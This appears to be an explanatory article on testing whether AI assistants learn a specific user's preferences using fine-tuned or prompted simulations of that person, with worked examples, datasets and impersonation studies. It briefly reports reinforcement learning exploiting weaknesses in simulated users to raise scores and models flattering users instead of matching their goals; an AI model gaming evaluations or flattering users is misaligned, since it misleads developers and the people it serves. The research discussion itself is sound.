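# Testing whether AI assistants learn a user's preferences by simulating specific people

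## How a simulated person is built and used to test an assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude increasingly adapt to the person using them. Some keep notes from past conversations and consult them later, and some research systems adjust the model itself to one person's ratings. Developers need to test whether an assistant has learned what its user wants, but few users will test every new version. One alternative is to train a language model on a particular person's messages and use it in that person's place. The assistant is then the system under test, and the model that plays the user's side of the conversation is a user simulator. Developers often call a simulator a digital twin when they want it to answer as one real person would.

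Simulated users appeal to researchers mostly for practical reasons. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 crowdworkers to hold 909 conversations with nine models about mathematics problems and document writing. A conversation took more than twenty minutes. The human evaluation cost about 10,000 US dollars, and the best simulated users cost less than 3% of that. Repeatability matters as much as money, because a research team can rarely bring back the same people for the next round, and those who do return remember the last one. An unchanged simulation starts each test in the same state. It can also be tested with far more systems than a person would tolerate. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) had each simulated user hold 320 conversations with 16 role-playing systems.

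### Learning one person's preferences

An assistant can please a user without learning anything about her, because correct, clear answers suit nearly everybody. It has learned a preference only if evidence from her leads it to treat her differently from a typical user, and that treatment suits her better.

General answer quality and fit to a particular user are hard to tell apart in a score. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in *Personalized RewardBench*. They took questions for which they had a list of what the asker wanted covered, then had a model write one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. Human annotators rated both kinds highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness (about 4.9 out of 5 for answers that followed the list, 4.3 to 4.7 for those that avoided it). For coverage of the personal list, the ratings were about 4.9 and 1.5. Ma and colleagues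 then tested reward models, which score answers and serve as a training signal for assistants. Without any information about the user, these models still picked the answer that followed the list in up to 75.94% of cases. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what one person wants and what people want in general, though the small gap in general quality may also have helped. An assistant that gets three out of four answers right on such a test may therefore have learned nothing about the user.

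An assistant can know things about a user and still not give answers the user prefers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, where one answer used stored personal memories and the other did not. When the model had ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. When it was instructed to bring in personal context wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

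### Building the simulation

A fine-tuned simulation is a user simulator whose weights, the numbers that determine its output, were trained further on one person's writing or messages. Building one starts with that person's side of many real conversations. Zhu and colleagues had roughly 1,000 messages from each of five volunteers.

The next step is to train a model to produce the user's messages, where developers normally train it to produce the assistant's replies. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flipping the Dialogue* with some 344,000 ChatGPT conversations, training a model to produce the user's next message from the conversation so far. The model also learns to produce a marker that ends the conversation after the assistant's last reply, because simulating a person includes predicting when she will give up or have what she came for. A conversation with five user messages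 therefore yields six training examples.

Before any training, the researcher sets aside some of the material to test later whether the simulation resembles the person or has merely memorised her. This held-out data should consist of whole conversations. If the researcher holds out single messages at random, the training set will contain the messages on either side of them, and often the same names, complaints and turns of phrase. Naous and colleagues held out whole users, which suits a model of users in general but not a simulation of one person.

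Retraining an entire large model for each person would be wasteful, so most projects use a LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation). The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small set of added ones. *Small Is Enough* (2026), which concerns rewriting AI-edited text in a user's own style, gives the arithmetic. For each weight matrix $W$ in the model, the adapted version is

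$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices, $r$ is their shared inner dimension and $\alpha$ sets how strongly they count. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers; with $r = 16$, its adapter holds about 131,000, less than 1% as many. A laboratory can therefore store one base model and a small file per person. There is a price. As *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) reports from earlier work, such updates take in less new material than full retraining does, though they also disturb the model's existing abilities less. In either case training should count errors only on the person's own words. The assistant's replies serve as context, and a model that also had to predict those would partly learn to write like an assistant.

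The next step is to check the model, commonly by measuring its perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word). A perplexity of 5 means that the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among five equally likely tokens. On messages from users it had never seen, the larger model of Naous and colleagues scored 5.6, and a comparable model trained as an assistant scored 26.2. Low perplexity is evidence that a model writes like its source, but only held-out choices or ratings can test whether it would choose between two answers as the person does. Training on messages provides some information about preferences, since people write things like "shorter please", but only about the preferences they state.

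The cheaper alternative is a prompted persona. A general model receives a description of the person in its prompt, with instructions to act accordingly, and its weights stay unchanged. This takes minutes, and it works for people who have left too little text to train on. But the underlying model is still an assistant. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* (Lin and Tomlin, 2025) describes a simulated beginner in linear algebra who understands every explanation at once, and a simulated shopper who accepts the first decent espresso machine because nothing in the prompt gives it a reason to hold out. Such users make the system under test look better than it is. In the experiments of Naous and colleagues, an assistant solved 74.6% of coding and mathematics tasks with a prompted model as the user, and 57.4% with a model they had trained for that role.

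### Talking, judging and holding the answers

A simulated person can play three roles in a test. It can talk to the assistant, supplying the requests, corrections and changes of subject that the assistant has to learn from. It can judge which of two answers the person would prefer. It can also provide a fixed set of preferences for checking the assistant's guesses.

Different models can do these jobs. Dou and colleagues treat the simulated user and the rater as separate components, and the rater may be an ordinary LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a human. If such a judge scores a conversation with a simulated person, the person's tastes affect the result only to the extent that they came up in the conversation. A simulation can also judge without talking to the assistant. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) presents a prompted model that receives examples of one evaluator's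 past decisions and predicts new ones. It first predicts whether the evaluator would have a preference, and then which option they would prefer.

The most controlled arrangement is to write an answer key of the simulated user's preferences in advance, which makes the assistant easy to score. In the benchmark of *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulated user has a list of hidden preferences and reveals each one only when the assistant asks a question related to it. It answers any other question with a reply such as "no particular preference". The simulated user in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) answers from a written profile or says it does not know. A fine-tuned simulation has no such written preferences, so a researcher who wants an answer key has to make one by giving the simulation many choices and recording its picks.

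### One test from start to finish

Ruth, an invented user, is a school librarian who has sent an assistant about 1,000 messages in 240 conversations. She types in lower case, wants the answer in the first line, dislikes bulleted lists and expects the assistant to tell her when she has a fact wrong. With her consent, a researcher trains an adapter on 200 of the conversations and holds out the other 40. Ruth also spends an evening picking the answer she prefers from each of 100 pairs of answers to her own questions, and the researcher keeps those choices out of training.

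The simulation passes the first check, with far lower perplexity than the base model on the 40 held-out conversations. It does less well on the second, picking the same answer as Ruth in 66 of the 100 pairs.

The test compares a plain assistant with one that takes notes on its user. The note-taking assistant starts out knowing nothing about the simulated Ruth and has twenty conversations with her. Early on, the simulation asks for a letter about overdue books, gets a bulleted list of points to include, and replies "can you just write it", which the assistant notes. After the twentieth conversation, the researcher freezes the notes and gives both assistants thirty new requests from the simulation. The simulation then judges each pair of answers, unlabelled and in both orders, and picks the note-taker's answer 21 times. Finally, the simulation chooses one option from each of forty more pairs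 to give the researcher an answer key, and the note-taker correctly predicts 27 of those choices.

This may be a success, but many people who ask for a letter just want the letter, so the assistant could have got the same 21 wins if the notes had only pushed it towards habits that most users like. It could also have got them if the simulation had picked up Ruth's lower-case typing but little of her taste, in which case the assistant has learned to satisfy the simulation rather than Ruth. To judge whether that happened, the researcher has to know how good 66 out of 100 is.

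### What an agreement score is worth

Suppose the researcher builds simulations of Ruth and nine other people. Each person and each simulation chooses between the plain assistant and the note-taking one.

| Number of people | The person chose | The simulation chose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | note-taking | note-taking |
| 3 | note-taking | plain |
| 3 | plain | note-taking |
| 1 | plain | plain |

Six of the ten people prefer the note-taker, and so do six of the ten simulations. Aggregate agreement, which is how well simulated users reproduce a group's average answers or its overall ranking of systems, is therefore perfect. Individual-level agreement, which is how well each simulation reproduces the choices of the person it stands for, is four out of ten. A company could use these simulations to decide which assistant to sell, but they would be useless for finding out whether the assistant suits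 Ruth.

Four out of ten is a worse score than a researcher would get by guessing "note-taking" for all ten people, which would be right six times. The score from predicting the typical person's answer for everyone is called the population baseline. A simulation has to beat it before anyone can credit the simulation with knowledge of an individual.

People do not always agree with themselves, which sets a practical upper limit for a simulation, called the self-consistency ceiling. If eight of the ten made the same choice a week later, the ceiling would be eight. Real ceilings are low. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% for pairs where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where their first preference was slight. The ceiling can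 also be estimated by comparing a person's judgements on two different scales. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people rated and ranked four models, and the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 68.8% of cases.

The ceiling is a rule of thumb, since a simulation could in principle beat it. Suppose Ruth has a steady leaning on every pair and follows it 80% of the time. She will repeat her choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), but a simulation that gets every leaning right will match 80% of her choices. If she still repeats herself 68% of the time but wavers more on some pairs than on others, the true limit lies between 68% and 80%.

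The 66 matches from Ruth's simulation mean little on their own. They would be impressive if the population baseline were 50 and the ceiling were 70. But if the typical person's choice matches Ruth's in 62 pairs, the simulation has added only four matches, which could easily be luck in a test of 100 pairs.

### How different are people's rankings?

Simulating specific people assumes that people differ enough for the typical answer to be a poor guide. Evidence for this comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Its leaderboard pools everyone's votes. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked up to 20 models separately for each of the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times, then compared each user's ranking with the pooled one. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two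 rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.04, and for 57% of users it was below 0.1. They conclude that a single leaderboard actively misleads people choosing a model.

Each person cast too few votes to support that conclusion. Users averaged 59 votes each, and each vote compared two models, so a typical model appeared about six times in a person's record. Twenty models form 190 possible pairs, and 59 votes cover less than a third of them. If a person would truly favour a model 60% of the time, there is still a 46% chance that it won't win more than half of six comparisons.

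A rough calculation shows how large this effect is. Suppose all 115 people have identical tastes, and assume the models' true win rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points. Six comparisons per model add random error with a standard deviation of about 20 points. One person's observed win rates would still correlate with the true ones at only about 0.6, or about 0.43 for a person with only 25 votes.

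Gârbacea and colleagues also obtained an average of 0.43 from the same votes with a different formula. The 0.04 comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength $\beta$, sets the probability that $a$ beats $b$ at $\beta_a/(\beta_a+\beta_b)$, and finds the strengths that best fit all the votes at once. The 0.43 comes from Elo ratings, a method from chess in which every model starts level and gains or loses a few points after each vote. Because both formulas used the same votes, differences in taste cannot explain the tenfold gap. Scarce data is a likelier explanation than Gârbacea and colleagues' suggestion that Bradley-Terry picks up individual nuance while Elo smooths it towards the aggregate. A person's Elo ratings start equal and move only with that person's votes, so smoothing pulls them towards a tie, not towards the crowd's ranking. With scarce data, a model may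 win every one of its few comparisons, which leaves it with no finite best-fitting Bradley-Terry strength. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) also warns that the method becomes unreliable when the comparisons break up into poorly connected groups. Splitting each person's votes in half and comparing the two resulting rankings would test this explanation directly.

The same study found some evidence of real differences. A predictor that used the topics and style of a person's questions had 35% less error on Elo ratings than the population baseline, and 12% less on Bradley-Terry. However, the comparison included 18 people, and the team had tuned the predictor's design on those same 18.

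Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) provide better evidence in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They fitted one statistical model to about 115,000 Arena votes, explicitly allowing for random variation in each vote. They estimate that the best single language model for a user differs from the best one for the average user in 53% of cases. The benefit of giving each user their own best model would be modest, winning only 55% of comparisons against giving everyone the same one. Choosing among ten finished answers with full knowledge of the user's tastes would win 65%, compared with 54% for choosing based on the request alone. In their simulations, a system that inferred a user's tastes from 40 past choices and then picked one model for that user won 53%. Even these estimates may overstate how much people differ, because the analysis treats votes as independent and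 cannot fully separate differences between people from one person's changes of mind.

### The PRISM dataset

Arena's records contain little about who the voters are, so much of the research on simulated individuals relies on PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected in late 2023 (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each person filled in a survey about their background and values, wrote a short description of how an AI model should behave, and then held up to about six conversations, some on personal values or controversial subjects. In the opening turn of each conversation, participants rated answers from up to four models using a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 rated answers, each linked to a pseudonymous profile.

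PRISM therefore covers many people but has little data on each, averaging about 18 messages and 46 ratings per person. Zhu and colleagues had about 1,000 messages to train each adapter. Because PRISM has so much less data per person, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a single simulator across many participants. They gave it each person's earlier conversations as context and kept these separate from the messages it had to produce.

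## The proposals, and what such a test could show in principle

PRISM has a little data on each of many people. Several writers have instead proposed collecting as much data as possible about one person, then testing how well a model can stand in for her.

### One person's archive and one judge

The most detailed plan is *Guardian Angels*, by the independent writer Gwern (2025). He wants people to have a model that emulates their personality, values and preferences, does work for them and screens their messages for attacks. He calls it a guardian angel, and the person it serves is its principal. Here the simulation is the assistant itself rather than a stand-in user for testing other assistants, but both uses need a model that chooses as one particular person would. Gwern has proposed several ways to check whether a model does this.

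He planned to start with himself in the summer of 2026. The prototype would be an off-the-shelf model with fewer than 100 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about one gigabyte of his own text, a collection few people could match. The text includes chat logs with more than a million of his messages, millions of words from his website, and his posts on Twitter, Hacker News and LessWrong.

To tune the model, Gwern would hold back a sample of his writing, such as his recent comments, and minimise the loss on it, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. A computer can calculate the loss without human input, so AI agents could try different training recipes and data formats and keep whatever lowers it. Recent comments are better than random ones because the model then has to predict what he writes next, sometimes on subjects that the training text never mentions.

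His other checks require his own time. He would train several versions of the model, use them to generate informative questions for him, score each version on how well it predicted his answers, and occasionally replace the worst. He would also invite questions from his readers, have the model draft answers, and endorse or edit each draft.

The loss is an objective number, but Gwern holds that "there is no leaderboard" for understanding what one's principal wants. In his view, public benchmarks reward generic ability because they set everyone the same tasks, and only the principal can recognise an answer as what they would have said. He therefore thinks the only meaningful evaluation is "longitudinal and n = 1", meaning that one person judges the model over a long period. Besides perplexity, he would track how often that person endorses the model's answers and how heavily they edit its drafts.

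If Gwern is right, a simulated judge can save a person some work between her own judgements but can't replace those judgements. But his single judge has weaknesses too. Someone who reads a fluent draft before forming her own view may endorse an answer she would never have given. One reader who replied to him on LessWrong had fine-tuned models to match the reader's own behaviour, and saw no way to distinguish matching a person's goals from flattering them. That is one person's experience, but it is a reason to prefer the test in which Gwern answers first and the models try to predict his answers.

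### Questions that identify the respondent

Gwern doubts that an archive is enough. He argues that daily life is predictable and that people rarely face unusual choices or write down what they want, so passive recordings soon stop revealing anything new. Good questions should reveal more with less data, and in *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys* he proposes a way to train a model to ask them. The method starts from existing personality and morality questionnaires, stored as triplets of a question, an answer and the respondent's ID.

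1. Train a language model on the triplets, so that it can predict a respondent's answers and also estimate which respondent gave a set of answers.
2. Take one respondent and go through every question that person answered. Find the one whose answer most increases the probability of the correct ID.
3. Make that question and answer the start of an interview. Repeat the search with the remaining questions until the ID is easy to predict.
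4. Build such interviews for all respondents and train the model on them, so that it learns to ask informative questions early.
5. Create synthetic people. Have the model write a new interview, give the imaginary respondent a new ID, and retrain. The model can now answer any question as that person.
6. Put a very large set of new questions to perhaps 10,000 synthetic people, build interviews from their answers as before, and train again.

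The last two steps are there because the questionnaires contain only a few thousand fixed questions, and Gwern wants an interviewer that can make up its own. In both rounds the reward for the $k$-th question is the increase in the log-probability of the right respondent $i$:

$$\log P(i \mid q_1,a_1,\dots,q_k,a_k) - \log P(i \mid q_1,a_1,\dots,q_{k-1},a_{k-1})$$

With 1,000 equally likely respondents, an answer that 100 of them gave raises the probability of the right ID from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a gain of 3.3 bits. A question that splits the group in half yields one bit, and ten such questions are enough to single out one person.

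The search in step 2 is flawed because it uses a person's answer to a question when deciding whether to ask it. Suppose everyone has some unusual trait that only 1% of people share. Each person's interview would then open with a question about their own trait, because a "yes" gains 6.6 bits. But a new user would be asked about somebody else's trait and almost certainly answer "no". The average gain would be 0.08 bits, far less than from a question that splits people evenly. Gwern could fix this by ranking questions on their average gain across everyone who has given the same answers so far.

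A harder problem is that an assistant can identify a person without knowing what she wants. The name of Ruth's school would almost identify her but wouldn't tell an assistant how she likes her letters written. Questionnaires about personality and values limit this problem, but free-form questions bring it back. The synthetic people are also only as varied as the model that generated them can make them, so an interviewer trained on them may be poor at learning what is unusual about a real person.

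### Clicks, cameras and long histories

Most people have written too little for Gwern's approach. *Screencasts could be scalable data + evals for single-user emulation*, a draft posted on LessWrong in reply to him, suggests recording their screens. In one proposed test, the model is given ten posts from a person's Twitter feed and predicts which she will click. In another, it predicts which sections of a technical article she will read or which concepts she will look up. The author has built an app that records the screen and webcam at four frames per second, along with the user's inputs. It had collected about eight hours of data, and the author estimates that storing a year of recordings would cost less than $150.

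Such recordings need no labeling and capture choices that people never put into words. They can also produce misleadingly high scores, because the author clicks on few posts. If she clicks on one in ten, a model that always predicts "no click" will be right 90% of the time. A more informative test would have the model rank the ten posts and check how high it places the one she clicked.

*Lifelogging for Alignment and Immortality* goes much further, proposing that 1,000 volunteers wear cameras during all their waking hours for five years, at a total cost below two million dollars. Researchers would then train models to predict each person's next action from all of that person's recordings. Gwern's objection to passive data applies to both proposals, but it matters less for testing assistants, because most requests to an assistant are ordinary too.

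Neither recording proposal has the simulated person talk to an assistant. Lin and Tomlin (2025) do want this in *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?*, mainly to train assistants. They argue that a short description leaves too much about a person unspecified. Two people who say they know how singular value decomposition (a technique in linear algebra) works may mean very different things, and a simulator given only that sentence may behave like the average person who says it. A long history of one person's conversations can narrow this down without anyone describing her. Public datasets typically have only one or a few conversations per person, so Lin and Tomlin see an advantage for companies whose users return repeatedly with real tasks. They leave open how much history a good simulator needs.

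Naous and colleagues also want more personalised simulators. They suggest starting from their general user model so that each new simulator needs less data, but they propose this for groups of users and particular domains. Testing an assistant on a fine-tuned simulation of one person therefore combines the personal archive from Gwern's proposal with the simulated conversation from research on user simulators.

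### What people write and what they want

All these proposals start from what a person wrote or did, but the test is about what she wants. Ruth might type "thanks, perfect" to end a conversation and then rewrite the letter herself. Lin and Tomlin give the example of someone booking a hotel who doesn't remember that she likes having a gym until she sees one advertised. A reply to Gwern raises the harder case of a woman addicted to sports betting. Should a model that shares her preferences find her better odds or help her stop? Her messages and clicks might all suggest that she wants better odds.

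A simulation therefore needs both a behaviour model and a preference model. The behaviour model gives the probability $P(m \mid h)$ that the person will write message $m$ after conversation $h$. The preference model gives the probability $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ that she would prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ for request $x$. The behaviour model can be trained on messages, but the preference model requires choices or ratings, preferably ones she made after using the answers. Prompting the behaviour model to choose between answers, instead of collecting these data, only predicts what she would write if someone asked her which she prefers.

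Lin and Tomlin also separate the part of a simulator that talks from the part that scores. In earlier work, they gave the talking part a vague description of the simulated user's preferences and showed it exact scores only when the assistant made a concrete proposal. The assistant can't learn everything it needs from such a user by asking, so it has to make suggestions and learn from the reactions, as it would with many real people.

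Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, provide the best evidence that a simulation can get the conversation roughly right and the judgement wrong. They used recorded video calls between strangers who then rated how much they liked each other. They simulated the calls of 355 real pairs (710 people), using prompted personas built from each person's other calls. After each simulated call, the model estimated how much the two people would like each other. These estimates correlated at 0.28 with the pairs' real average ratings, compared with 0.32 when the same model read the real calls. The correlation disappeared when they substituted another pair's simulated conversation.

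The personas were much worse at matching individual people's judgments. Even after reading the real call, they identified which of the two people had liked the other more in only 53 to 54% of pairs, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Giving a persona its owner's average past rating brought its scores closer to the owner's, but the persona then relied too much on that average and too little on the conversation.

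When a LoRA adapter trained on the participants' speech made the personas sound more like their owners, the correlation for pairs fell from 0.28 to 0.13. But this was a poor test of fine-tuned simulations because all participants shared one adapter, each contributed only about 1,200 words of excerpts, and speakers repeated whole sentences in 74% of the simulated calls. A separate preference model looked more promising. Ye and colleagues trained a small statistical model on other real calls to combine a persona's answers to seven questions with its owner's questionnaire and rating history. Including the persona's answers raised the correlation with individual ratings from 0.20 to 0.26, although the confidence interval for the improvement just reached zero.

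### How much of a score carries over to the person

Suppose a simulation does have a preference model and agrees with the person some of the time. The following derivation uses invented numbers to illustrate how well an assistant would do with the person if it does well with the simulation.

Every choice has two options. The simulation matches the person with probability $q$, the assistant matches the simulation with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. The assistant can match the person in two ways. Either it matches the simulation and the simulation is right, which has probability $aq$, or it misses the simulation's choice when the simulation is wrong, which has probability $(1-a)(1-q)$. With only two options, the two errors cancel out. The probability that the assistant matches the person is therefore

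$$p = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

An assistant that matches the simulation 90% of the time matches the person only 58% of the time if $q = 0.6$ (0.54 + 0.04), and 74% of the time if $q = 0.8$ (0.72 + 0.02). The same formula can be written as

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2q-1)\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

So the assistant's lead over a coin flip with the person is $2q-1$ times its lead with the simulation, which is 0.2 times at $q = 0.6$ and 0.6 times at $q = 0.8$. Improvements shrink in the same proportion, so a new version that does ten points better with the simulation will do two points better with the person at $q = 0.6$ and six points better at $q = 0.8$. Even an assistant that predicts the simulation perfectly will be right about the person only as often as the simulation is.

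In Ruth's case $q$ was 0.66 and the note-taking assistant's $a$ was 0.675 (27 of 40), so the formula gives 56% agreement between that assistant and Ruth. If the population baseline is 62%, guessing what most people like would be more accurate than the assistant's predictions.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Without it, $a = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$ are compatible with any agreement from 50% to 70%, and Ruth's figures with anything from 33.5% to 98.5%. Agreement with the person will be lower than the formula predicts if the assistant tends to match the simulation where the simulation is wrong, which may happen when both use the same data or underlying model. Training the assistant against the simulation can have the same effect. Lin and Tomlin warn in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* that reinforcement learning will exploit any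 unrealistic weakness that raises the score, such as a prompt that makes the simulated user cooperate when a human wouldn't.

The researcher can avoid the assumption by having the note-taker predict Ruth's own 100 choices once it has finished its twenty conversations with the simulation. This measures $p$ directly and takes no more of Ruth's time.

### The popular answer and the swap test

A simulation may also contain less information about a particular person than $q$ indicates. Suppose Ruth's simulation gives the typical person's answer in 80 of the 100 pairs and a different answer in the other 20, of which 12 are right and 8 are wrong. Its score is then 62 + 12 − 8 = 66. An assistant can learn about Ruth in particular only from those 20 answers, and two in five of them are wrong.

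A simulation of a specific person may do little more than give popular answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that digital twins given extensive personal data were only modestly more accurate than a model given the same prompt for everyone. An assistant that always gives the popular answer would score well with such a simulation. Gwern complains in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* that most research on "preference learning" only predicts what is popular and treats disagreement between people as noise.

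A swap test can detect an assistant that has learned nothing specific to its user. The researcher takes the assistant that adapted to Ruth and scores it on a simulation of someone else, in this example an invented man called Omar. Suppose each simulation picks the more popular answer in 70% of pairs, and Ruth's unusual preferences are unrelated to Omar's. The table shows how three assistants would score.

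| Assistant | With Ruth's simulation, before any conversations | With Ruth's simulation, after twenty conversations | With Omar's simulation, after the same twenty conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the popular answer | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Learns what most people like | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Learns some of Ruth's own preferences | 70% | 80% | 66% |

A before-and-after comparison shows that the assistant that gives popular answers has learned nothing, but it makes the one that picks up general tastes look successful. The swap test detects both failures, because each assistant does as well with Omar's simulation as with Ruth's.

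The before-and-after measurement is still necessary, because the swap test overstates what an assistant has learned. The assistant in the bottom row scores 14 points higher with Ruth's simulation than with Omar's, but only 10 of those points are improvement with Ruth's simulation after its conversations. The other 4 come from a drop in its score with Omar's, because it applied ten of Ruth's unusual preferences to him though he shares only three of them.

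Some simulations are also easier to please than others. To allow for this, the researcher should adapt a second copy of the assistant to Omar and score both copies on both simulations. If $s_{RO}$ is the score of Ruth's assistant with Omar's simulation, and the other scores follow the same pattern, the individual effect is

$$\frac{(s_{RR} + s_{OO}) - (s_{RO} + s_{OR})}{2}$$

If Omar's simulation gives every assistant an extra ten points, they cancel out.

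The exaggeration can be large in real data. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, trained a model to sort a news article into one of 15 categories using six earlier articles from the same user's history. It was right 79.4% of the time with the user's own history and 69.2% with a random other user's, a gap of 10.1 points. But a model they trained without histories was right 77.1% of the time. The user's own history therefore raised accuracy by only 2.3 points, and most of the gap arose because the wrong history misled the model.

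Much of the gap also came from differences in topic. When Romanova and colleagues removed the text of the earlier articles and left only their six category labels, swapping users still produced 86% of the original gap. Replacing a user's history with a similar user's lowered the score by only 3.6 points. For users whose data was not used in training, the drop was 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Sorting news articles depends more on topic than on taste, so a swap test of assistants may give different numbers. But if Ruth's assistant does better with her simulation than with a stockbroker's, it may only have learned that she asks about libraries. Another school librarian would be a fairer comparison.

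Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, matched the content more closely by replacing records from a user's history with other users' records that were similar in context, length and relevance to the request. The user's own records raised the log-probability of the correct output by 0.041 per token, and the matched records raised it by 0.024. More than half of the benefit therefore did not depend on whose records they were. When training their system, they also counted a history as personal only if it worked better than no history, because otherwise a harmful history could count as personal if other people's histories were even worse.

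Swapping in a similar person's profile does not always reduce performance the least. *PRIME* (2025) predicted which replies would change a person's mind in online debates, then replaced both the person's text profile and the LoRA adapter trained on that person's history with those of other users. The person's own versions worked best, as expected. Performance fell most with those of the most similar users and partly recovered with those of less similar users. The paper attributes this to the system having learned fine-grained preferences. Since this result conflicts with the news experiment, a swap test should include both similar and dissimilar people.

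### Conditions for a valid test

How closely a simulated user must resemble a real person depends on what the researcher wants to claim. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) uses simulated users only to check that an assistant's behaviour adapts over time as intended, and does not treat the results as estimates of the benefit to real users. For that purpose, a simulated user needs steady preferences but doesn't have to resemble anyone real. An assistant that fails to learn steady preferences from a simulated user who reveals them freely is unlikely to do better with a real person.

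To claim that the assistant has learned what Ruth wants, the researcher needs a test that meets stricter conditions:

- The simulation predicts Ruth's held-out choices clearly better than the population baseline does, on the kinds of request that the assistant will face.
- The assistant starts without any data about Ruth and learns about her only by talking to the simulation.
- The assistant does better on new requests after the conversations than before them, and a copy with its memory switched off does not.
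- Most of the improvement disappears with simulations of other people, including people who ask about the same subjects.
- The adapted assistant also beats one that its developers built to work without information about the user.
- The adapted assistant predicts Ruth's own held-out choices better than it did before the conversations, or Ruth prefers its answers in a blind comparison.

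## How well models trained on a person's writing reproduce that person

A simulation that stands in for someone has to make the choices that person would make, but most researchers have tested whether it writes like them, which is easier to measure. They usually run a version of the Turing test, where a judge reads text from a person and from a machine and tries to tell them apart. *Who are you?* (2026) recounts that Turing's original game already involved impersonation, with a woman and a man pretending to be her, both hidden from the person questioning them.

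Most modern versions of the Turing test measure whether a machine can pass as human, and machines do well. In a public game with more than 1.5 million players, people who chatted with a bot for two minutes recognised it as a bot only 60% of the time. Passing as a particular person is harder, especially when the judges know that person.

### A model of Daniel Dennett

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collecting four answers to each from the model without picking the best. Then 425 people tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

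The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his real answer from the five options 51% of the time. The researchers had expected 80%, and guessing would give 20%. Readers of philosophy blogs scored 48%, and ordinary participants did little better than chance. On two of the questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. If experts either recognised the real answer or guessed among all five, a score of 51% means they recognised it about 39% of the time.

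Dennett was a favourable case for imitation because he had spent decades publishing arguments on the subjects the questions covered, and GPT-3's pretraining data probably included a good deal about him. Even so, some of the model's answers got his views wrong.

### Friends, relatives and strangers

Later experiments used ordinary people's private messages. In *Panza* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models on their own email and asked readers to identify suspicious replies. Readers flagged 64% of the emails from an untuned model, but also 24% of the genuine ones. A simulation's pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the real person passes.

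Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) measured both in *IMPersona*. They fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on individual people's message histories, using LoRA adapters. Then 114 people chatted for three minutes at a time with someone they knew or with an imitation, and said which they thought it was. The systems impersonated 12 people, and most also had a memory module that looked up facts from the person's old messages.

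| Who was on the other end | Judges said it was the real person |
|---|---|
| Best prompted model, with memory | 25% |
| Model fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 25% |
| Model fine-tuned on 4,000 examples, with memory | 35% |
| Model fine-tuned on the full history, no memory | 42% |
| Model fine-tuned on the full history, with memory | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

If half the chats had been with the real person and half with the best imitation, these judges would have been right 63% of the time. With the best prompted model in place of that imitation, they would have been right 73% of the time. More training data clearly helped. Memory added two points, which is well within the margin of error, but it made the imitations more convincing on questions about the person's life.

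The judges often identified the models by asking about last night's game or the weather outside. That matters little for testing assistants, since an assistant has no reason to quiz its user. Shi and colleagues also describe fine-tuned models sometimes changing topic or opinion mid-conversation, which matters more because an assistant can't learn a preference that its simulated user doesn't keep.

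People who rarely texted the person were easier to fool, even if they were close friends or siblings. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, 2026) found a similar pattern using more than ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Judges picked the reply most likely to be the volunteer's from several candidates. None of the simulations passed with the volunteer's acquaintances, but they did much better with strangers. Many studies use strangers as judges because they are easy to recruit, so those studies probably overstate how well the simulations imitate people.

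### Famous authors and Amazon reviewers

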